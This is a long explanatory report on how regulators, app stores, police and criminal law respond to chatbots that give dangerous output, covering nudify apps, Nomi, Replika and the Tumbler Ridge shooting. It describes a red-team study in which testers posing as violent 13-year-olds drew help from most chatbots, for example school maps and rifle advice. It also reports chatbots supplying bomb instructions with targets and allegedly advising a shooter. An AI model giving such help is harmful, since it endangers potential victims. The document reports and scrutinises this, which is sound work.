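The attorneys general asked for written commitments by January 16, 2026. It is unclear whether Luka, Nomi or Chai gave any. Unlike eSafety's transparency notices, the letter carried no penalty for failing to respond. Ignoring it is still risky, because an attorney general who later sues can point out that the company was warned. Many attorneys general can also demand documents during an investigation, before they decide whether to sue.

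The letter concentrates on "sycophantic" and "delusional" output. Sycophantic output flatters or agrees with the user to gain their approval. Delusional output is false or likely to mislead the user, including by making the chatbot seem human. Chail's conversations with Sarai could be examples of both, but a correct, unemotional bomb recipe fits neither definition.

The officials mention chatbots that encouraged violence, including one that supported the idea of shooting up a factory, and they ask companies to prevent such outputs for children. But a company could meet every request in the letter about flattery and delusion and still have a chatbot that would give adults weapons instructions. As with eSafety's questions to Nomi, the underlying laws cover more than the listed concerns.

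Most of the evidence cited in the letter comes from news stories and tests by a parents' group, although many of the offices had also received similar complaints directly. The Garante's case began with press reports too. A published investigation that other people can check therefore seems more likely to start a case than a single complaint. For a user with screenshots, complaining to their own state's attorney general is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and creates a dated record.

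### The same test for ten chatbots

None of these authorities had published a test of whether Replika would help somebody plan an attack. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran such tests on Replika in late 2025 and published the results on March 11, 2026. They also tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI.

The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland. They used 18 scenarios and collected 720 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, which would be 72 per chatbot if divided evenly. Besides school shootings and synagogue bombings, the scenarios included knife attacks and bombings of political parties. Taken as a whole, the conversations gave the chatbots good reason to stop. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots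 Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the prompts contained clues to the imaginary boy's intentions, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time, so Replika was among the eight. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 percent of responses. Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of responses, compared with an average of 12 percent for all ten. Character.AI encouraged violence outright in seven cases.

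Replika's result is especially awkward for Luka because the company told the Garante in 2023 that it was working to keep its chatbot out of harmful conversations. The service is also officially for adults only, so a real 13-year-old should not have been able to use it. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier defended the app by saying that nobody can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat". That is true of strange conversations like Chail's, in which he described himself as a Sith, a villain from Star Wars, but it is a poor excuse for helping a boy who talks about violence and then asks about weapons.

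The percentages combine very different kinds of help, so they need to be read with some care. ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus, and Copilot gave detailed advice on rifles after a remark about needing to be careful. Anyone who cites the study in a report to an authority should attach the most serious answers from the app in question, because the overall rate doesn't show how dangerous each answer was.

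Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called the risk "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as proof. Claude's results show that a chatbot can refuse most of these requests, but not that a company of five people could achieve the same on its own. Such a company might come closer by building on a model that already refuses them.

Three of the largest companies responded. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, according to *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, a story by the news agency AFP published by GMA News. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, according to Engadget. Only Meta described a fix made because of the report. Google and OpenAI would probably have released new models anyway, and only repeating the same scenarios could show whether those models refuse more often.

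Neither article quotes a reply from Replika or from Microsoft, the maker of Copilot, so the articles don't show that small companies ignore such reports while large ones deal with them. A quick statement from a large company is not strong evidence that anything has changed, because large companies have press offices and expect journalists' questions.

Luka did not answer several requests for comment from Chow about the FTC complaint. But after the Garante blocked it in Italy, Luka sent the authority six letters in less than five months, attended a hearing, and offered restrictions that nobody had formally required.

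## Nudify apps: what Apple and Google do with reports

The Garante could block Replika only in Italy, but Apple and Google can take an app off sale in every country at once. Their contracts with app companies let them do this without a court order or a new law. The best evidence of how they use this power on small companies comes from "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. An American watchdog group tested such apps three times in 2026 and reported its findings to Apple and Google.

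### Three investigations in one year

The Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words like "nudify" and "undress" for its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published on January 27. It tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list that the news channel CNBC had shared. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They counted apps that produced nudity or put the women in bikinis or other minimal clothing. They found 64 such apps, 38 of which were in both stores. AppMagic, an analytics firm, put the apps' combined downloads at more than 705 million and their lifetime revenue at $117 million.

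In April the group repeated the exercise more systematically, using new accounts and checking the first ten results for each of seven search terms. About 40 percent of the apps it found could undress women, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps, and their search boxes suggested terms that led to more.

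| Store | Apps found in January | Removed | Apps found in April | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 47 | 27 | 18 | 15 |
| Google Play | 55 | 31 | 20 | 7 |

By its own count, Apple removed 28 apps in January. The April removals may include apps that the group found outside its main searches, so 15 out of 18 may overstate the share Apple removed. Google said in April that its enforcement was continuing.

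At least four of January's apps were on Google Play in April. It is unclear whether Google had removed and reinstated them or never removed them, and nobody seems to have counted the apps that returned after a removal. Two of the four, DreamFace and RemakeFace, had stopped producing nudes but still put women in bikinis. A lawyer for another, Reface, said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. An app that is still in the store may therefore have already been reviewed, and some of the disagreement is about whether bikini images count as violations.

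The third investigation, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), came out on October 19. This time the testers set up accounts for a 13-year-old boy. Both stores now blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but other terms, including "face swap" and "AI photo editor", still led to 135 nudify apps. Parental controls didn't prevent this.

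The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The group used more search terms than in January and tested more results for each, so these totals don't show that the problem grew thirtyfold. The average of about 40 million downloads per app also suggests that the list includes popular photo and video editors that can be used to undress people. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly describes the full $3.9 billion as revenue that Apple and Google made. At the stores' top commission of 30 percent, the two companies would have received at most about $1.2 billion.

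News of a network of more than 400 apps and websites broke in November. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) traces the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The apps looked like ordinary tools and revealed their deepfake features only after installation. Apple removed 19 of them, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

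Both stores act when given a list of offending apps, sometimes within a day. They are much worse at finding new ones themselves, even when a researcher can find them by searching the store for an obvious word.

### How the stores check a chatbot

Every app in Apple's store has been reviewed by people Apple's *App Review Guidelines* call experts. Review works reasonably well for apps whose behavior doesn't change, such as a flashlight. A chatbot's answers come from its provider's servers, and the provider can switch models the day after approval without submitting a new version to Apple. To find a dangerous answer, the reviewer would also have to think to ask about a subject like explosives, perhaps several times. The developers in the November network had to hide their deepfake tools from reviewers, but a careless companion app company wouldn't need to hide anything, because it may not know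 that its chatbot gives dangerous answers.

Apple's rules explicitly cover chatbots. Developers are responsible for what their chatbots do, and must filter objectionable material, give users a way to report content and respond to their concerns in good time. The reports go to the developer, as they do under Google's policy, so the five people behind the companion app could add a report button and then ignore the reports.

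Apple's rule on weapons doesn't fit bomb instructions well. It prohibits "depictions that encourage illegal or reckless use of weapons and dangerous objects", which seems to have been written with pictures and games in mind. Two other rules suit a chatbot better. Apple may reject an app that "behaves in a way that risks physical harm", and it rejects apps that "solicit, promote, or encourage criminal or clearly reckless behavior". A report to Apple about either bomb or suicide instructions could cite the rule on physical harm. A reviewer can apply that rule without knowing whether a bomb recipe works, because a visible attempt to teach bomb-making is risky enough to justify rejecting the app.

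Apple changed its rules twice in 2026 in ways that could help. In June it set out what it does when it finds forbidden content, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple asks the developer to remove the content and provide a plan for complying in future. Depending on the response, it may take the app down until the developer can show improvements. In egregious or repeated cases, it can remove the app at once and expel the developer. A chatbot has no single item to delete, so the plan is the useful part. It gives a small provider a reason to build a filter, which OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy didn't obviously do.

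On October 16, Apple extended the same rule to "AI content creation apps". Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, quotes the new text, which names fake intimate images as a particular problem. Apple announced the change three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. It is debatable whether a text-only companion chatbot counts as a content creation app, but one that also sends pictures of itself probably does. The revision doesn't mention instructions for weapons or suicide.

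### Reporting an app from outside

Anyone can complain to the stores directly. Google Play lets users flag an app as inappropriate from the menu on its page, and Apple has a "Report a Problem" link. It is unclear how often these complaints lead to action, because the documented removals mostly followed a different kind of report. The Tech Transparency Project gave both companies a list of apps it had tested when CNBC was about to cover the story. Bloomberg News had the same role as CNBC in April.

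A threat of legal action also worked quickly. On Thursday, July 16, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters demanding that they remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). By Saturday Apple had taken down several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). A user with screenshots would do well to send them also to a group or a journalist who covers the stores.

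Some small developers fixed the problem as soon as the testers wrote to them. Bizo Mobile, a Polish company whose dress-up app had undressed a test figure, agreed that "the app should not behave in this way" and released a corrected Android version the day it replied, but the iPhone version needed more time. A Tokyo developer, whose app Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat used an xAI model, told the Tech Transparency Project that he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation, renamed the app and raised its age rating from 16 to 18.

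xAI's own app, Grok, refused the testers' requests to undress women that April, but the Tokyo app complied while using Grok to generate the images. As with Kumma and Curio's rocket, the safeguards around a model seem to matter as much as the model.

Emails to two other developers, the companies behind the companion chatbot app Adult AI Chat and the photo editor Movely, bounced. That alone appears to break Apple's rules, which require developers to provide an easy way to contact them and to keep their details accurate and up to date. A bounced email is useful in a report about dangerous answers because Apple can check it quickly and it explains why the reporter didn't simply ask the company to fix the app.

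### Chatbots and dangerous instructions

There seems to be no documented case of Apple or Google removing a chatbot because it gave instructions for weapons, suicide or self-harm. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since the stores rarely publish their reasons for removing a particular app. Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025, according to Rijo, and some of those developers may well have offered dangerous chatbots. But if either store had removed a well-known companion app over its answers, the press would probably have reported it.

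Nobody has properly tested how the stores respond to reports of dangerous chatbot answers. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found several companion chatbots and tried to get pictures of undressed people from some of them, but it didn't hold conversations with any. A group could repeat the project's method with questions about explosives and self-harm, then send Apple and Google the results to see what they do.

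Nomi would have been a natural candidate for removal in 2025, after it gave Ciriello bomb instructions and suggested targets. According to one report at the time, Google Play considered the app suitable for children of 12, and according to another, Google Play had removed it in Europe because of the EU's AI Act.

The age rating comes from a second-hand summary, The Outpost's *AI Companion Chatbot Nomi Raises Serious Safety Concerns with Unfiltered, Harmful Content* (2025), but it fits the way ratings work. The Tech Transparency Project explains that both stores base ratings on developers' descriptions of their apps, though Google points out that a separate body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. This process can produce absurd ratings. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* mentions that Apple had listed some of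 January's apps for children as young as four.

Nomi's developer described the app as "adults-only", according to NewsBytes' *This AI chatbot was caught promoting terrorism* (2025), so a rating of 12 would mean the developer had described a much milder app when answering the rating questions. eSafety later found that the four companion services it questioned relied on the stores' ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. A company could therefore tell a store that its app was harmless, then rely on the store to keep children out.

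NewsBytes's claim that Google Play removed Nomi for European users "due to the EU's AI Act" is doubtful. The article gives no source, and neither Google nor Nomi appears to have confirmed it. When it came out, only the first parts of the Act applied, which banned some manipulative kinds of AI but didn't order app stores to remove companion chatbots. Nomi may have withdrawn the app itself as a precaution, much as Chub AI withdrew from Australia. Because the reason is unknown, the case can't count as a store acting on a report. Europeans could still open Nomi in a web browser.

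### What removal changes

When the stores removed some of the apps in the October investigation, the copies already on the test phones kept working. A companion app removed from a store can therefore keep explaining bomb-making to people who already have it. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, by contrast, affected bears that people had already bought.

The provider can also send new users to a website. Apple recommends this to developers who don't like its rules: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." In the EU and Japan, iPhone users can also get apps from other companies' marketplaces. Apple applies only some of its rules to those apps, including the one on physical harm but not the one on weapons.

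Removal from the app stores would still hurt a small company. It would have to find customers without a store's search results and persuade them to enter card details on an unfamiliar site. It would also need its own payment firm, and people could report the app to that firm too. For an app with no web version, removal from both stores would cut off nearly all new users.

### Laws that apply to the stores

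The codes that Australia uses to protect children from suicide instructions also cover app stores. The stores had until September 9, 2026, to assess their risks and determine their duties. One duty is to check the age of anyone who downloads an app rated R18+ (adults only). Apple announced such checks in February. Until then, the App Store's age controls had worked only if parents switched them on, according to eSafety. A store that breaks the code risks the same maximum penalty as a chatbot company, but Apple and Google have far more business to lose in Australia than a company like Nomi and can't easily leave.

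However, the age checks will depend on accurate ratings. If a developer rates a companion app as suitable for 12-year-olds, nobody has to prove their age to download it. In Australia, it may therefore be worth reporting the wrong rating to the store and to eSafety along with the dangerous answers. A store can hardly refuse such a small request, and correcting the rating would put the app behind an age check. Adults would still be able to get the bomb instructions, which eSafety's new removal powers don't cover.

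Utah and Texas have also focused on age. Laws they passed in 2025 require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app, although opponents challenged the Texas law in court. Like the age checks in Britain and Australia, these laws do nothing for adults.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more useful to a person with screenshots. It requires services that host other people's content, including app stores, to let anyone report illegal material and to tell that person what they decided. But the store hosts the app, not the conversation, so Apple or Google could reply that the illegal material is on someone else's servers.

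### Commission, publicity and small companies

Sherman, who campaigns for the women's rights group UltraViolet, argues that Apple and Google should answer for apps they profit from. The companies have a conflict of interest, since they take up to 30 percent of subscriptions and sell the advertisements that nudify apps buy. But commission is a poor explanation for leaving small apps in place. Even at the full rate, January's 64 apps would have earned the two companies a combined $35 million or so over the apps' lifetimes, a negligible sum for either. A companion app that earned a million dollars a year would bring in at most $300,000 in annual commission, and responding to one bad news story could cost more than that in lawyers' and press officers' time.

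It seems more likely that the stores don't look hard until somebody makes them. Checking what thousands of AI apps will do takes a lot of work and never ends, whereas removing 27 apps from a list takes little. The money may matter more with the popular editors in the October count, where the commission could reach hundreds of millions of dollars and a removal would anger many customers.

Apple and Google seem to be more patient with large companies. In January 2026, they removed dozens of little-known apps but kept X and Grok in their stores, even though three US senators had asked them to remove both over the sexual deepfakes. Apple did threaten to remove apps like Grok under its rule on user content, according to MacRumors. By April, the Grok app refused the testers' requests. Apple's threat may have contributed, but so may the investigations by Ofcom and other regulators at the time.

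A small provider can't expect a private warning and months to respond, which is hard on an honest developer who has made a mistake. Bizo Mobile, for example, needed only a polite email. If Apple follows the procedure it published in June, such a company would get a chance to fix its app before losing its income, and Apple would remove only the apps of companies that ignore the request. The five people who haven't answered their support email in two weeks may still open a message from Apple about their listing.

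## Tumbler Ridge: what police can do with a report about a chatbot

Apple and Google can take an app away from its users, but they can't find out whether a user is about to hurt somebody. The police can, if someone tells them. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before shooting herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had reviewed her conversations with ChatGPT, closed her account and decided not to contact the police.

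### The account OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user who was describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not notify the police. CP24 (2026) reports that after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and confirmed that its staff had considered a referral the year before.

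Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, according to a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. When a company bans a user without telling the police, it can lose track of that user, and the police don't know to look for them.

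It is disputed who decided not to tell the RCMP. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty lawsuits filed in September by people present at the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. If the plaintiffs are right, trained investigators recognised the danger but the wrong people made the final decision, whereas Kwon's account would mean that the rule for contacting police was too narrow.

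OpenAI has effectively conceded that the rule was too narrow. O'Leary wrote that the company had changed its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and police experts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. She wrote that under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

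OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it made the change (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*), but "several months" before February 26 would put it before the attack. In that case, the closed account already met OpenAI's own standard while Van Rootselaar was still alive, and nobody had gone back to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later offered British Columbia's premier a review of previously flagged accounts (The Tyee, 2026). The federal AI minister also said OpenAI would recheck old cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

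OpenAI published its rule in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) on April 28. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is almost the same as before, but the company now applies the more flexible criteria. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, though Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline for comparison. That is a little over two referrals a day, from a service that already had 800 million weekly users the year before. OpenAI has not published how many cases its reviewers looked at or how many of the people they reported were dangerous, so outsiders cannot judge whether this is too few or too many. The company plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

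### What the chatbot may have told her

The argument in Canada began with OpenAI's silence about a user and now also covers ChatGPT's answers. In September, Mother Jones described conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly gave Van Rootselaar a vivid account of what a shotgun would do in a classroom. The article does not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that the chatbot had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026).

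If these accounts are accurate, the same conversations would have justified both a threat report about the user and an output report about the product. OpenAI would have had to send the threat report to the RCMP and the output report to itself. Its February commitments mostly concerned the police. The Tyee's commentator called Altman's later commitments to the premier significant, but thought they resolved a narrower question than the one Tumbler Ridge raised.

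On October 30, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the company's post, which promised less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also become more cautious when a user's recent chats show warning signs. Unlike a better referral rule, these changes would protect people from users whom no reviewer notices.

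British Columbia's privacy commissioner is the only Canadian authority known to be examining ChatGPT's answers. The office asked OpenAI in February how its applications had interacted with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation covers the potential for ChatGPT's responses "to influence behaviour", so it goes further into the product than the Garante's fine against Luka did. More than eight months after its first request, the office was still in dispute with OpenAI over documents.

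### A provider with nobody to read the alerts

OpenAI failed to send a report even though it had software to flag the account, reviewers to read it and an investigations team to judge it. It had built part of this system after a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. An OpenAI investigator found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days earlier. The company then created AutoInvestigator, an internal channel that alerts staff when a user seems to be becoming more dangerous, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article in The Star.

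A small provider may have no one to review conversations for threats. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety when eSafety questioned them. If a user of such an app describes a plan to attack a school, probably nobody at the company sees the message or considers whether to refer it to police.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that judging a threat means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. He and others on his team have police backgrounds. A five-person team that writes companion characters can't be expected to investigate users this way, and it doesn't need to. It could have a filter that flags statements of intent to kill, a named person who receives the alerts, and a written rule that this person calls the police whenever a life may be at risk.

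Privacy law allows such a rule. American companies generally may not hand over users' conversations without a judge's permission, but they may in an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury. OpenAI (2026) uses that standard in its policy on police requests and requires only a good-faith belief that the emergency exists. A small company could quickly adopt the same standard.

A company also needs someone on duty at weekends. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. Anthropic described this as its process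 "working as intended", but nearly four days would have been far too long if the threat had been serious, and a company with no process would probably take longer.

The model supplier won't necessarily make up for a small provider's lack of staff. Its classifiers may scan what a user types into someone else's app, but the supplier usually knows only the developer's account, not the user's name or address. It would have to alert the small provider and rely on it to respond. A user who sees another member of an app's community describe a plan should therefore call the police before asking the company to preserve the conversation.

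### When giving instructions is a crime

Unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, the screenshots of the companion app's bomb instructions don't name a suspect. Police could still investigate the company if ignoring the report were itself a crime.

In the United States, the closest offence is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999. It prohibits teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. It applies to companies as well as individuals and carries up to 20 years in prison. To convict, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant either intended the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or gave it to a particular person knowing that person intended such a crime.

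An ignored output report shows that the five people knew their chatbot would explain bombs, but it doesn't prove that they wanted a bombing or knew of a user who was planning one. Even gross carelessness isn't enough. Congress required intent or knowledge because chemistry textbooks and mining manuals also explain explosives, and the First Amendment protects most such writing. The Justice Department had advised in a 1997 report on bomb-making information that a new law should depend on the speaker's intent or knowledge.

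Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, explained over the internet how to make explosives, including to an undercover FBI agent who had talked about using them in an attack. He pleaded guilty under 842(p) in 2020 and was sentenced to 30 months in prison. An agent could have the same conversation with a companion app, but a court would have to decide whether the company knew what the agent had told the app. No court seems to have answered that question about a chatbot.

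The company would be in much greater legal danger if it ignored a threat report. If someone warns it that a named customer is planning a bombing, and it lets the chatbot keep coaching that customer, prosecutors can at least argue that it knew about the plan. Suicide instructions fall outside 842(p) because suicide is not a federal crime of violence.

British law asks less about purpose, and three of its terrorism offences could apply to instructions for weapons.

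| Offence | Conduct | What the accused must have known or intended | What an ignored warning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) (US) | Teaching or distributing information about explosives or weapons of mass destruction | That it would serve a federal crime of violence | Very little |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 (UK) | Collecting, recording, possessing or viewing online information likely to be useful to a terrorist | What the information is; no terrorist purpose needed, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | The company can't deny knowing what its chatbot writes |
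| Terrorism Act 2006, section 2 (UK) | Spreading a terrorist publication, or running a service that lets others obtain it | Intent to encourage or assist terrorism, or recklessness about it | Evidence of recklessness |
| Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 (UK) | Giving instruction in making or using firearms, explosives, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | No terrorist purpose needed, but a purpose wholly unconnected with terrorism is a defence | Little, if the company only wants to sell subscriptions |

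A warning matters most for the offence of spreading terrorist publications. A company that has read and understood a report about bomb instructions but done nothing has knowingly taken a risk, which is roughly what recklessness means. A company of five would also be easier to hold responsible than a large one, because English law usually traces a company's guilt through its senior people, and in a tiny company the person who ignored the report may well be the director.

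Material that is useful to terrorists counts as a terrorist publication only if it also looks to its readers as if someone made it available wholly or mainly for terrorists to use. A bomb recipe from a general companion app probably fails that test. Nomi's answer to Ciriello is more likely to meet it, because it came with suggested targets. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a private answer from a machine is a publication. No British chatbot company appears to have faced such a charge.

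Section 58 can put the person making the report at legal risk, because somebody in Britain who saves screenshots of working bomb instructions has the kind of record it covers. Saving them to report them ought to be a reasonable excuse, but the law explicitly recognises journalism and academic research and doesn't mention concerned members of the public. It is safer to send the evidence promptly, avoid sharing it with others, and ask the police whether to keep a copy. The app's other users can also become suspects, since anyone who asked for the instructions and read them may have committed the offence. British police who receive a report of such an output might therefore be more interested in the company's logs than in its filter.

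None of this helps much if the company is in California. Extradition normally requires conduct that is criminal in both countries, and being reckless about terrorism isn't enough to violate 842(p).

### Jonathan Hall's terrorist chatbots

Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, made AI the theme of his annual report in July 2025. He was more concerned about chatbots that recruit than about recipes. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) describes how Hall talked on Character.AI to a chatbot whose creator had presented it as a senior Islamic State commander. It tried to recruit him and freely glorified the group. Hall then briefly made an Osama bin Laden chatbot, which expressed the character's beliefs just as openly.

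Hall concluded that a chatbot can cause harm but has no legal responsibility, so it can't be prosecuted. It isn't clear that anyone is criminally liable when a model built for harmless purposes produces something harmful that its maker did not expect. He suggested that Parliament might need a new offence of making or supplying a program "specifically designed to stir up hatred" over race, religion or sexuality.

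Such an offence would cover the builder of a propaganda bot but not the makers of the companion app, who designed it to be good company. Bomb instructions also needn't involve hatred of anyone. A law for careless providers would have to punish different conduct, such as failing to fix a known flaw after a proper warning. That would be closer to the duties regulators enforce than to terrorism law, and a regulator can order a repair, which is more useful than a trial two years later.

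Allen, a researcher on extremism, agrees that the danger is possible but finds the evidence thin. The popularity of romantic chatbots is weak evidence that people will fall for terrorist ones, and the Islamic State commander chatbot seems to have been made as a joke. Chail's is still the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping to radicalise someone towards political violence. But Hall's statement that Chail was also the only known attacker to discuss his plans with a chatbot is out of date. Allen lists cases from 2025 in Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States in which people used AI while planning attacks, some of them involving improvised explosives. These cases suggest that instructions for attacks are a more urgent problem than radicalisation, but Hall's proposal doesn't cover them.

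British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Florida's attorney general is already conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI under existing law, Bond reports, because the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The Florida case involves an attack, a suspect and a very large company, so even a conviction might not show how the law would apply to a small app whose instructions nobody is known to have used.

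### Where a report to the police goes

The FBI takes tips from the public by phone and online at its National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia. In 2018 it told Congress that it received about 1.5 million a year. Staff have to decide quickly which tips to send to a field office. They naturally ask who is planning something, where and when, and someone reporting the companion app can't answer any of those questions.

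Even a detailed threat report can fail to reach the investigators who could act on it. On January 5, 2018, a caller told the FBI's tip line about Nikolas Cruz's guns, his desire to kill people and the possibility that he would attack a school. The FBI later acknowledged that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami office, but had not. On February 14, Cruz killed 17 people at his former school in Parkland, Florida.

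Britain had a similar failure with Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. Between 2019 and 2021, officials had referred him three times to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism. A review the government published in February 2025 found that Prevent had closed his case too early, partly because he had no clear ideology. He later admitted making the poison ricin and committing a section 58 offence by possessing an al-Qaeda training manual. In both countries the authorities knew who the person was and still misjudged the danger, so they are unlikely to prioritise a report that doesn't name anyone.

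Each FBI field office has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator who could understand the screenshots. The coordinator deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and keeps in touch with local laboratories and companies. A 2009 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found gaps in the coordinators' training, but it is too old to show how well they are trained now. If a chatbot gives instructions for a chemical or biological weapon, asking the local field office for its coordinator seems better than using the general tip line. The coordinator may be able to tell whether the instructions are dangerous and can telephone the company behind the chatbot, but can't order it to install a filter.

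In Britain, anyone can report terrorist material online to the Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, which the Metropolitan Police has run since 2010. Its officers judge whether the material breaks terrorism law and ask the company hosting it to take it down. By 2018 the unit had got more than 300,000 items removed, largely through voluntary cooperation. This approach suits a video or a bomb manual at a fixed web address, but with a chatbot the unit would have to ask the provider to change how its product behaves. A five-person company that has ignored a customer might well respond to the police, but there is no published evidence that the unit has tried this.

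No police force in any country appears to have acted on a report about a small chatbot's output. Police rarely announce that they have telephoned a company, so some may have acted without publicity. Their recorded dealings with chatbot companies mostly concern people they are already investigating. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It received only ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one.

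Sending the police an output report can still be worthwhile if the answer included a target, as Nomi's did, or concerned a weapon that could kill many people. The same evidence should go to a regulator and the model supplier on the same day, because the police may reasonably decide they have nobody to investigate.

### Whether companies should have to report

Tumbler Ridge revived the argument over whether companies should be legally required to report dangerous users. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now runs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a payment may be linked to a crime. He thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible.

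Marple also thinks OpenAI has a reason to keep quiet. To report a user who has been planning a shooting, it must hand over the conversation, which may show the chatbot supplying useful scenarios. Any threat report from a chatbot company may therefore also contain an output report against the company itself. OpenAI says it is cautious for a different reason, that an interrogation can be very distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless. Both can be true, but a legal duty to report would at least oblige the company to hand over conversations that embarrass it.

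Zadig believes a duty could make things worse. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If the law made companies search on behalf of the police, courts might treat them as agents of the state and find their searches unreasonable. Prosecutors could then be unable to use the evidence.

The rules on child sexual abuse material suggest a way around this. American companies must report such material when they learn of it, but they do not have to look for it. Appeals courts have mostly relied on that freedom when rejecting the argument that companies act for the state. A duty to report threats could work the same way, but it would then reward the companies that look least. OpenAI, which scans conversations, would have to report what it found, while a small provider that reads nothing could comply without reporting anything.

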